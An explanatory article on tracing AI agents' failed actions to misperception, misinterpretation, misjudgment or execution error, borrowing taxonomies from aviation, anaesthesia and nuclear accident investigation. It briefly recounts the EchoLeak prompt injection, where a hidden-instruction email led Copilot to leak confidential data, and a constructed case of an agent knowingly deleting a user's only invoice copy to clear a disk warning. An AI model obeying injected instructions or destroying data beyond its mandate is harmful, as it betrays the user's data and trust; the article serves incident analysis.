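# Tracing AI agents' failed actions to misperception, misinterpretation or misjudgment

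## From seeing to acting: the stages at which an agent can fail

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, observing the results as it goes. A computer-use agent receives screenshots of an ordinary desktop and issues mouse clicks, keystrokes or typed commands. An embodied agent acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a driverless car. Many agents of both kinds are built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

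An AI agent's mistake can arise at several stages. The agent may have missed a fact it needed, drawn a wrong conclusion from the facts it had, understood the situation but chosen badly, or chosen well but carried out the action incorrectly. Accident investigators in aviation and nuclear power have long sorted human errors in this way, and researchers now do the same for AI agents. Telling these errors apart starts with understanding how an agent works from one step to the next.

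### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for desktop control by its Claude models, describes a cycle. The model receives a request and replies with one or more actions, such as a click at given coordinates. A program on the developer's side performs them and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot, and the model replies again. The cycle ends when the model returns no more actions or the program reaches a cap on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same steps for its own models. In both cases the program, rather than the model, takes the screenshots and moves the mouse, and it can introduce errors of its own.

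Researchers usually formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. *HybridCUA* (2026), which describes an agent that mixes mouse actions with typed commands, separates the complete state of the computer from the little that reaches the agent: the current screenshot and the text output of its last command. In *EvoCUA* (2026) the agent gets the screenshot and nothing else. Write $L$ for the instruction, $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. One step, as *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) formulates it, is then

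$$(z_t, a_t) = \mathrm{VLM}_\theta(L,\; o_{1:t},\; z_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1}).$$

At each step, the agent receives the instruction and the whole history of the run, then produces reasoning and an action. The action changes the computer, which yields a new observation for the next step. The full record of a run's observations, reasoning, actions and results, in order, is called its trajectory.

The formula has a single function where a human account of acting would have several stages. Spelled out, they look like this:

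| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The state of the computer, or a robot's surroundings | A screenshot and command output, or camera images and sensor readings |
| Interpretation | The observation, the instruction, the history of the run | An account of what is there and what it means for the task |
| Projection | That account and a possible action | The result to expect from the action |
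| Choice | The expected results and the goal | One action |
| Execution | The chosen action | A click at a pixel, a keystroke, a motor command |
| New observation | The changed state | The next screenshot or camera frame |

A driverless car might interpret a cluster of pixels as a pedestrian at the kerb, project that the pedestrian is about to step out, choose to brake, and execute that choice. The stages come in the same order as on a desktop, but the car has less time because the street keeps changing while the software computes, whereas a folder window mostly stays the same.

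Only the two ends of this sequence reliably leave a record. A VLM can go from screenshot to click without writing down how it interpreted the screen or what it expected the click to do. Some designs expose one of these stages. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) adds a separate model that predicts the next screen for each of several candidate actions and can simulate a few steps from each predicted screen. This lets researchers inspect projection, though agents that already had tutorials to follow gained little from the added model.

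*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. It uses these categories to generate hypotheses about observable flaws, explicitly without assuming human-like cognition. The middle stages, understanding and decision-making, are therefore partly a way of describing agents' behavior, and words such as "understood" and "believed" have only that meaning here.

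### Situation awareness, and what comes after it

The first half of the loop matches an older idea from research on pilots. In 1988 Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) illustrates these three levels with examples from the cockpit. At Level 1 a pilot perceives other aircraft, mountains or a warning light. At Level 2 the pilot understands what these mean for the mission, for instance that enemy aircraft in a certain pattern and place have a certain objective. At Level 3 the pilot projects how those aircraft are likely to attack. A novice may perceive everything an expert does and still understand much less of what it means.

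Decision and action come after all three levels of situation awareness and are not part of it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley draws the model as a chain from awareness to decision to performance, with feedback to the start. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) describes the same model as a loop through the state of the environment, awareness, decision and action. The separation matters because good awareness does not guarantee a good result. Endsley and Jones expect poor performance when a person's picture of the situation is incomplete or wrong, when the person does not know or work out the correct action, or when lack of time or some other limit keeps the person from carrying it out.

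Four kinds of failure follow, once the first circumstance divides at the line between Level 1 and the levels above it:

- Misperception: a needed fact was missing from, or wrong in, what the agent took in (Level 1).
- Misinterpretation: the agent took in the facts but drew a wrong conclusion about what they meant or what would follow (Levels 2 and 3).
- Misjudgment: the agent understood the situation well enough and still chose an action it should not have chosen.
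- Execution error: the choice was sound but the agent carried it out wrongly.

AI safety researchers use the phrase "situational awareness" differently from Endsley's "situation awareness". *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's capacity to recognise its own nature, understand its training and deployment, and reason strategically about its circumstances. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews both Endsley's three levels and models' ability to recognise when they are under evaluation. A model with that ability may still misread the name of a folder.

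### One deleted folder, four failures

In a constructed example, a bookkeeper tells a computer-use agent in December 2026 to archive last year's invoices. The working disk holds two folders, Invoices_2026 and Invoices_2025, listed newest first. The bookkeeper explains that the archive drive already has a copy of every closed year, so the agent only needs to delete the old folder from the working disk. Nobody has copied the 2026 folder. The working disk has no recycle bin, and a warning in the corner of the screen shows that the disk is nearly full.

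The agent should select Invoices_2025 and press Delete. In each of the following four runs, it instead clicks Invoices_2026 and presses Delete.

In the misperception run, the program has shrunk the screenshot so far that the last digit of each folder name is illegible. The agent reads the upper name as Invoices_2025 and the lower one as Invoices_2026. It makes no other mistake. It knows that last year was 2025 and that a copy exists, and it clicks where it means to, so its action would have been right if the digit had been legible. This is an ordinary hazard. Anthropic lists file names in a sidebar among the things that may be illegible at a screenshot's default resolution, and supplies a zoom action for reading them.

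Misperception includes both facts that never reach the model and facts that are plain in the screenshot but that the model misses. Endsley and Jones trace information from the world through a technical system and a display to a person, and some can be lost at each step. For an agent, information passes from the disk to the screen to the screenshot to the model. A fact can be lost before it reaches the model because another window covers it or because no picture would show it. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on giving agents better access to desktop controls, points out that screenshots usually do not encode whether a button is enabled or has the keyboard focus.

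In the misinterpretation run, the folder names are sharp, and the agent correctly reads both of them and the date on the desktop clock. But it takes "last year" to mean the latest year in the list and concludes that it should remove the 2026 folder. A better image would not have prevented this error, because the agent failed to use the date to work out what "last year" meant.

That is a failure at Level 2. A Level 3 failure can end in the same click. In this version, the agent knows that the upper folder is the current one, but it wants to clear the disk warning and expects a deleted folder to go to a recycle bin, where the bookkeeper can recover it. It understands the situation but mispredicts the effect of deleting the folder. If it had known that deletion on this disk is permanent, it would have left the folder alone.

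In the misjudgment run, the agent gets that right too. It has identified the current folder and knows that no copy exists and that deletion is final. It deletes the folder anyway, because it is the larger of the two and removing it clears the warning at once. No further fact about the disk would have changed the action. The agent needed to weigh its options differently. A full disk is a nuisance, but the only copy of a year's invoices is not the agent's to destroy, and it could have asked. Calling this a misjudgment requires a standard for what the agent should have chosen, which here is what the bookkeeper evidently wanted. The other three verdicts depend less on such a standard, because an investigator can check a folder name, the likely effect of a deletion or where a click landed against the facts.

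An execution error can occur even when the model reads and interprets the screen correctly. The sample code in Anthropic's guide assumes a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels and shrinks each screenshot by a factor of about 0.88 to fit the limit on image size. The model gives coordinates for the smaller image, so the program has to divide them by 0.88 before it clicks. If the row for Invoices_2025 is 300 pixels down the real screen, it is 264 pixels down the screenshot. The model decides to delete the 2025 folder and outputs a click at 264. If the programmer forgot the division, the program clicks 36 pixels too high on the real screen, which is the middle of the row above if the rows are 36 pixels apart. The Delete key then acts on whatever the click selected. The model can send the click, keystroke and screenshot request in one batch, so it may not see the screen again before the deletion. Dividing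 the coordinates by 0.88 would have corrected the click, and that step belongs in the program around the model rather than in the model itself.

A careful agent might check whether its action had succeeded. Anthropic recommends prompting for this, since Claude sometimes acts as if an action had worked without checking. In the execution run, the check would reveal the mistake too late to prevent it, since the agent would find the 2026 folder gone when it had meant to delete the 2025 one. In the other runs, the check would probably not reveal the mistake. The agent with the smudged screenshot would see one folder left and misread its name as Invoices_2026, the name it expects. The agents that misunderstood or misjudged would find the result they intended.

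### Why the outcome cannot tell them apart

Tests of computer-use agents commonly score the outcome of the task. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an evaluator gives the whole trajectory one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means success and 0 failure. All four runs get 0. They differ only in what happened before the click, which the score does not record. Inspecting the disk would not distinguish them either, because it is in the same state each time.

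The cause of a failure is harder to identify in longer tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* tests grounding, the matching of an instruction to the right element on the screen, with one instruction and one screenshot at a time. It does so because a failure in a multi-step task could equally come from misunderstanding the instruction, locating the wrong element or selecting the wrong action. *Tactile* finds as much ambiguity in a single failed step, which may be caused by anything from an out-of-date screenshot to an application that did not respond.

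People's actions pose the same problem. Before the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, the crew had clearance to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked "R". As Endsley recounts, they entered "R" in the flight computer, whose database used that letter for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course. The crew had pressed the key they intended but were wrong about which beacon it stood for. Someone who saw only the turn might have suspected a slip of the finger instead.

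Success is no better than failure as evidence of how well an agent understood its situation. An agent that always archives the lower folder in the list will archive the right year until somebody changes the sort order. Similarly, Endsley and Jones point out that good awareness makes pilots more likely to perform well, but that pilots with poor awareness can still perform well if they realise what they lack and fly accordingly.

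The bookkeeper has to decide whether to let the agent run again, and that decision depends mostly on where the mistake originated. Investigators of industrial accidents have faced the same problem. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* criticizes incident reports for giving "loss of situation awareness" as a cause, because the phrase explains very little. A finding that the cockpit did not display key data prominently, by contrast, leads to physical changes in the cockpit. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which compares people and language models on puzzle games with unstated rules, records wrong beliefs, planning errors and execution errors separately, because a wrong belief has to be replaced, while the other two require a change to the plan or the action.

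The failures the bookkeeper should expect next differ just as much. An agent that misread a smudged digit will do it again wherever the text is small, but may be dependable elsewhere. An agent that misunderstood "last year" may also fail on other instructions that depend on the date, and sharper screenshots will not help. The missing division will shift every click on that machine until someone repairs the program, after which the same model may work without trouble. If the agent knowingly destroyed the only copy, the bookkeeper has reason to worry about any task in which deleting something valuable would clear an obstacle, including tasks that don't involve invoices.

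## How aviation and control-room investigators classify errors

The three levels of situation awareness are coarse categories for errors. A pilot who never saw a warning light and a pilot who saw it and then forgot it both fail at Level 1, but the first may need a better display and the second a checklist. In 1995 Endsley therefore divided each level into subtypes. Some subtypes involve a person's mental model, a working idea of how something behaves.

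Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, applied this taxonomy to anonymous reports of errors and near misses from German hospitals. Their cases supply an example of each subtype:

| Level | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | An anaesthetist takes over a patient, and nobody mentions that the infusion lines hold concentrated adrenaline |
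| 1 | Data hard to detect | An emergency physician does not hear a beeper over the noise of the ward |
| 1 | Data not monitored | Staff move a patient without a monitor and discover very low blood pressure on arrival |
| 1 | Data misperceived | Someone takes a bag of emergency fluid for the similar-looking saline |
| 1 | Data forgotten | The adrenaline case again, if the handover did mention the lines |
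| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | An anaesthetist knows that the surgeon will use a stapler and that a suction catheter lies deep in the airway, but does not connect the two, and the stapler traps the catheter |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Staff misunderstand how an unfamiliar syringe pump works and give a large dose by accident |
| 2 | Over-reliance on defaults | A nurse prepares ketamine at the usual 50 mg/ml for a patient whose order says 1 mg/ml |
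| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | A scar from an old tracheostomy is visible, but the anaesthetist does not expect trouble inserting a breathing tube |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | A hip operation is going well until the bone cement goes in and the patient's heart rate collapses |

The adrenaline case appears twice because its subtype is unclear from the report. The anaesthetist called the handover "detailed", and may have heard about the lines and forgotten. It is debatable whether anyone made an error in the hip operation. The team expected a routine operation to stay routine, and an investigator who did not know about the collapse would be unlikely to fault them for that.

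Like situation awareness itself, the taxonomy leaves out bad choices and slips of the hand.

### How often each kind of error occurs

Debra Jones and Endsley made the best-known count in 1996. They used the taxonomy's levels and subtypes to classify the situation awareness errors in 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database to which pilots and air traffic controllers report voluntarily. About 76% of the errors were at Level 1, 20% at Level 2 and 3% at Level 3. The largest subtype by far was failure to monitor, at 35% of errors. Forgetting accounted for 8.4%.

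In nearly half of the Level 1 errors, the information was available but the crew did not look at it. An extra instrument would do little to help such a crew and might become another source of information that they fail to check. However, the count depends on what people write in voluntary reports. People can easily realise afterwards that they failed to check the altimeter, but they probably find it harder to recognise and describe a faulty expectation about where the traffic was heading.

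Schulz and colleagues followed a stricter procedure. They went through the German reports in consecutive order, discarding those that did not concern an individual hospital patient, until they had 200. Two experts analysed each case separately. They identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug or failing to do what would have solved the problem, and asked whether the decision that led to it resulted from inadequate situation awareness. If so, they assigned the error to a level. Where errors at several levels were connected, they coded only the most basic one. For example, if a doctor does not realise that a patient is short of oxygen because nobody attached the sensor, the case counts only as a perception error.

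They found situation awareness errors in 163 cases, or 81.5%. Perception errors made up 38% of all cases, comprehension errors 31.5% and projection errors 12%. These are shares of all 200 cases, whereas Jones and Endsley's are shares of the errors, so a fair comparison divides the German figures by 0.815:

| | Jones and Endsley (aviation) | Schulz and colleagues (anaesthesia) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 76% | 47% |
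| Level 2, comprehension | 20% | 39% |
| Level 3, projection | 3% | 15% |

The coding rule cannot explain why perception errors have the smaller share in the hospitals, because it pushes cases towards perception. Schulz and colleagues suggest that hospital staff have less uniform training than airline crews. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anaesthetist has to seek out information and decide, for instance, whether a pressure line in an artery is worth the risk to the patient. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. The 18.5% of cases without a situation awareness error include some in which the experts found no critical action or could not trace one to an error of awareness, so they cannot all be counted as bad decisions made on a good understanding.

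In Endsley's review of accidents among major airlines, 88% of the accidents that involved human error involved a problem with situation awareness. But in 26.6% of the human-error accidents, the crew decided poorly even though their awareness seemed adequate for the decision.

The two figures can add up to more than 100% because an accident usually involves more than one decision. For example, a crew might fail to notice ice on the wings, then correctly recognise that the aircraft is stalling but choose the wrong recovery, which would put the accident in both groups. If both percentages are shares of the same set of accidents, at least 14.6% (88 plus 26.6, minus 100) must have involved both kinds of problem. A scheme that allows only one label per accident, as in the German study, would record only one of them. The 88% figure is the share of accidents in which poor awareness played some part,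 so many of those accidents could also have involved bad judgment.

### Schemes that include the decision and the action

To classify a whole accident, investigators need categories for what people decided and did. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation. Shappell (2005) presents it as an adaptation of the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up.

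HFACS has four tiers. The lowest is the unsafe act itself, which is either an error or a violation. Errors come in three kinds:

- A decision error is a plan that the person carried out as intended but that did not suit the situation.
- A skill-based error is a failure in something the person does almost without thinking, such as handling the controls, scanning the instruments or remembering the next item on a checklist.
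- A perceptual error occurs when the senses mislead, as when a pilot misjudges height at night over water.

Violations are knowing breaches of the rules and may be routine or exceptional. The levels above the unsafe act are its preconditions, such as fatigue or poor communication in the crew, then unsafe supervision, and at the top organisational influences such as budgets and procedures. An investigator can therefore record both that a pilot misread an approach and that the airline had cut the training for it, without choosing one as the cause.

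"Perceptual error" in HFACS is a much narrower category than Level 1 in Endsley's taxonomy. If a pilot stops scanning the altimeter or forgets a checklist item, Endsley's taxonomy classifies it as a Level 1 error and HFACS as a skill-based error. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, found skill-based errors in far more accidents than perceptual errors. Much of the difference between this result and Jones and Endsley's 76% for Level 1 errors comes from how the two schemes classify lapses of attention, so the studies disagree less about pilots' failures to perceive things than the numbers suggest.

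The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a scheme closer to the stages of the agent loop. Its Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which Jing Xing and colleagues set out in a 2017 report, separates detection, understanding, decision-making and action. Researchers have since adapted it to AI agents. Its original purpose was to estimate in advance how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task, such as starting a backup pump in time. Analysts work out what each stage demands, how it could fail and what would make failure likelier, for example a confusing display or a shortage of time. In later versions of the method, if $p_i$ is the probability of failure at stage $i$, the probability that the crew fails at one stage or another is

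$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i),$$

with a separate term for running out of time. Suppose a crew has a 1% chance of missing an alarm, a 2% chance of misreading what it means, a 1% chance of choosing the wrong procedure and a 0.5% chance of turning the wrong switch. The total is about 4.4%. Almost half of it comes from understanding, so the plant would gain most by working on that.

The schemes line up only roughly with the four kinds of failure distinguished earlier:

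| Failure | Endsley's taxonomy | HFACS | IDHEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Level 1 | Perceptual error, or skill-based error if attention or memory lapsed | Detection |
| Misinterpretation | Levels 2 and 3 | Often decision error, for instance a misdiagnosed emergency | Understanding |
| Misjudgment | Not covered | Decision error or violation | Decision-making |
| Execution error | Not covered | Skill-based error | Action |

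HFACS is hard to map onto misperception, misinterpretation and misjudgment because its decision errors include both misdiagnosing an engine fire and diagnosing it correctly but choosing a bad response. An investigator therefore can't tell from that category alone whether a false belief caused the accident.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure by keeping a cushion of steam above the water. The valve should have closed seconds later, when the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

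A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve's electrical actuator had power, so it went out when the system sent the signal to close, even if the valve stayed open.

The operators also saw on a gauge that the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Water and steam were surging into the pressurizer because the valve at its top was open, while the rest of the system lost water. No instrument displayed the level in the reactor vessel, so the operators used the pressurizer level as a guide and concluded that the system held too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to replace the lost water.

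An investigator using Endsley's taxonomy could start at Level 1 with "data not available", because nothing on the panel displayed the valve's actual position. Other evidence was hard to detect or went unmonitored. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on the back of the control panel, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes.

But the operators saw the light and misunderstood what it stood for, much as the crew near Cali misunderstood the letter "R". That is a Level 2 error with a wrong mental model. The pressurizer gauge and a high temperature reading from the pipe beyond the relief valve support the same label. The operators noticed the high temperature but attributed it to a small leak that the valve already had. There is also a case for Level 3, because they did not foresee that cutting back the pumps would leave the core without enough water.

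It is harder to decide whether the crew misjudged. Their training called for reducing the flow if the system was too full, so the action followed from their false belief that it was. A critic could answer that the crew could not explain why the pressure was falling while the level rose, and that people who do not understand what a reactor is doing should not reduce its emergency cooling. On that view, the crew knew enough to choose the safer course. HFACS would record a decision error in either case.

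The classification's upper tiers would also have entries for the Three Mile Island accident. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water before they found the fault. No warning about that incident reached the Three Mile Island crew.

The best evidence for treating comprehension as the main failure is how the leak ended. A supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the readings, suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed, so the information in the room was enough to work out the problem. The control panel was also at fault, because a light showing the valve's real position would very likely have ended the leak within minutes. Either a better display or a better understanding would have been enough, so "data not available" and "wrong mental model" are both correct labels.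 Regulators addressed both by requiring plants to install direct indications of valve position and changing how operators trained for such emergencies.

### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Saying that the operators at Three Mile Island lost situation awareness would be true but would leave out the useful details in the account above. The aviation safety magazine HindSight (2016) compares the phrase to giving "a heart attack" as a cause of death.

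Some human factors researchers object to explaining errors by a lack of situation awareness. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepts the term as a description of something worth studying but warns that treating it as a cause makes the reasoning circular. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel took up this argument in 2004. *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) summarises their point that investigators blame an error on a lack of situation awareness, then cite the error as evidence of that lack. Dekker and Hollnagel called such notions "folk models", common-sense explanations that sound like findings but don't explain how the failure happened.

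*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) objects to the concept mainly because it relies on hindsight. An investigator knows how events turned out, and therefore which facts mattered, and can always find one that the operator was unaware of. On this account, loss of situation awareness is only "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now".

Dekker also worries about how the phrase is used outside the laboratory. By Dekker's account, it appeared in 85% of the Australian transport safety bureau's reports in 1996, and prosecutors have since used it. In one criminal case, they argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker imagines a lawyer asking an anaesthetist to agree that accurate situation awareness is integral to good care, then asking whether the anaesthetist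 knew of a drug reaction the patient had suffered eighteen years earlier in another state. The lawyer's first question comes almost word for word from a 2013 article by Schulz, Endsley and others.

Endsley replied in the same journal issue. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she argued that situation awareness is a valid and distinct concept with a theory behind it, that it helps designers improve systems, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. In a longer response, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she attributes the criticisms of her model to misreadings and points to the displays, automation and training that have come out of the research. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, largely agrees with her and argues in particular for keeping the distinction between awareness and choice.

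The charge of circularity is right about reports that stop at the general label "loss of situation awareness". It is weaker against the subtypes, because someone can check a claim such as "the panel did not show the valve's position" by inspecting the panel, without knowing how the accident ended. Endsley also developed a way to measure awareness independently of the outcome. An experimenter freezes a flight simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the pilot where the other aircraft are. The pilot's answers can be wrong even on a flight that ends well. Investigators of a real accident, such as Three Mile Island, can't use this method because nobody paused events to question the operators.

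Hindsight is harder to remove, because even with the subtypes, someone who knows the outcome decides which fact the operator needed. Schulz and colleagues concede that it is easy to say afterwards what a person should have been aware of, and insist that investigators establish what information was available at the time and under what conditions the person was working. They also say that in most cases their method cannot show whether the individual was responsible. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accept much of Dekker's complaint but propose a different remedy, which is to study awareness as something spread across a system of people and equipment. At Three Mile Island, that approach would have led investigators to the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

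### How often independent coders agree

If the labels mostly reflected the opinion of whoever applied them, two people working separately on the same reports would often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

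The German anaesthesia study shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. Its two experts, who were trained and used written rules, agreed in 90% of cases on whether there had been a situation awareness error. But such errors were so common that two people answering "yes" at random 81.5% of the time would agree in about 70% of cases, so the kappa was 0.69. The experts also classified each error by level, which separates failing to see from failing to understand. They agreed on the level in 66.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.48. These figures are from before they reconsidered and discussed the cases they had disagreed on.

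Results for HFACS vary more. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed fourteen papers, most of which reported acceptable agreement. Two of the three reviewers created the system. In a letter giving a personal view, Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, judged that the same body of studies did not provide enough data to show that the system is reliable. Burnham added that the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of HFACS had proved unreliable.

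*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test, again with the system's creators among the researchers. In it, 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day HFACS training workshops classified 95 causal factors from real cases, five for each of the system's 19 categories. The paper concludes that HFACS is reliable. But the participants were given the causal factors. An investigator first has to find them in a long and incomplete account, and two investigators may pick out different ones.

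*Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues) reports how closely three trained analysts agreed when coding two sets of observations from heart surgery. Their kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were 0.635 and 0.642 overall, and 0.660 and 0.726 for the preconditions for unsafe acts alone. Preconditions may have been easier to code because an observer can directly see or hear conditions such as a missing instrument or noise.

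Results were poorer in military air traffic control. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low consensus on the system's categories, both among controllers and among human factors specialists, so expertise in the method did not solve the problem. A paper with almost the same title is marked as retracted, so this one does not deserve much weight until the reason for that retraction is known.

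Even high agreement among coders would show only that they apply the rules the same way. Coders who all know how an accident ended can share the same hindsight bias, and a rule that assigns every connected error to the most basic level will produce consistent answers whether or not that level mattered most.

Errors are often hard to classify because the report lacks the necessary detail. Schulz and colleagues describe an anaesthetist who misses a change in a patient's condition while working without a pressure line in the patient's artery. The missing reading makes this a perception error. But if the anaesthetist decided against the line because of a poor grasp of how the patient was likely to fare, the error is one of comprehension or projection. A short written account rarely includes enough to tell which, and adding a third coder would not help. Somebody would have to find out what the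 anaesthetist was thinking when the operation began.

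## Carrying the categories over to AI agents

The German anaesthesia study often had no record of what the doctor was thinking. An investigator of an AI agent's failure may have more evidence, because the program that runs the agent can save every input and output. The investigator still needs to know which causes to look for. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan list possible causes, using methods adapted from aviation and nuclear power.

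Like HFACS, their framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. It has three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one job to the next. They come from its training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the program around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach.
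- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. They come closest to the harm, and the other two groups make them more likely.

In May 2025, for example, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The changed prompt was a system factor. If a customer-support agent gives generic advice because a lookup limit kept it from seeing the order history, the limit is a contextual factor. Some causes fit both groups, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting them in whichever group best helps to find a remedy.

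The four cognitive errors come from the 2017 report behind IDHEAS. An agent can fail to detect or attend to an input (observation), fail to work out what it means for the task (understanding), choose badly among possible actions (decision-making) or carry out an action wrongly (action execution). The paper illustrates them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a web application through Stripe, a payments company:

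- Observation: the agent overlooks an endpoint, an address where the application already accepts requests, and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it does not grasp what a subscription involves, so it does not realise that it must write code to bill customers repeatedly.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk.
- Action execution: it leaves out error handling as it writes the code.

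The first two are clear cases of misperception and misinterpretation. The card form is a misjudgment only if the agent knew that Stripe's version existed and was safer. The missing error handling is an execution error only if the agent meant to include it. If it never planned any, the mistake came earlier, though the finished code would look the same.

Ezell and colleagues use these categories to describe behaviour, not human-like cognition, so each label is a hypothesis to test. For instance, "The agent overlooked the endpoint" implies that the agent would have used the endpoint if someone had pointed it out.

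### EchoLeak and the records an investigator needs

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's email. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after the report.

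Ezell and colleagues could partly diagnose the failure from public information. The system factors were that Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious input or stop the confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was that an attacker could put text into an inbox that Copilot read. The researchers could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, and so acted on a false belief about who was giving the orders. Or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway, which would be a misjudgment.

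The answer affects how far to trust the fix. A filter that recognises this kind of email would have stopped the attack either way, but if the model cannot distinguish instructions by their source, a differently worded email may succeed. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

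The paper matches records to causes in general as well:

| Cause | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, logs of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | User's prompts, outside information such as web pages, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| All three groups, including cognitive errors | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, timestamps and other log data |

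An investigator who wants to rerun the incident also needs the exact model version, its settings and access to the system.

The paper counts the user's prompts and outside information as evidence about contextual factors but not about cognitive errors, which seems too narrow. Investigators need the exact input to tell whether an agent overlooked a fact or never received it. For the bookkeeper's agent, that means the screenshot at the resolution that reached the model, since a sharper copy would hide the cause.

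These records may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that developers can extend when an investigation begins, with longer storage for risky work such as purchases. Public incident databases are little help because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's logs.

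### Schemes built for computer-use agents

Researchers who test computer-use agents usually have the full trajectory, and several groups have written their own lists of errors. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers to test how well VLMs judge whether an agent has succeeded. Human annotators gave each of the 579 failed runs one or more of these tags:

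- Reasoning and planning: the agent perceives its environment correctly but cannot form a sound plan, perhaps because it does not know the software. Stopping too early and repeating the same actions also belong here.
- Action: the plan and the target are right, but the coordinates, keystrokes or command syntax are wrong.
- Perception: the agent extracts, interprets or monitors visual information incorrectly, for instance by misreading text or missing an error message.
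- Memory: the agent fails to keep, recall or update something from earlier in the run.

A fifth tag covers failures that the agent did not cause.

Annotators tagged 86% of the failed runs with a reasoning-and-planning error. This category includes false beliefs about how a program works as well as poor choices, and a run with this tag may also have a perception error, so agents did not necessarily see well and choose badly in 86% of failures.

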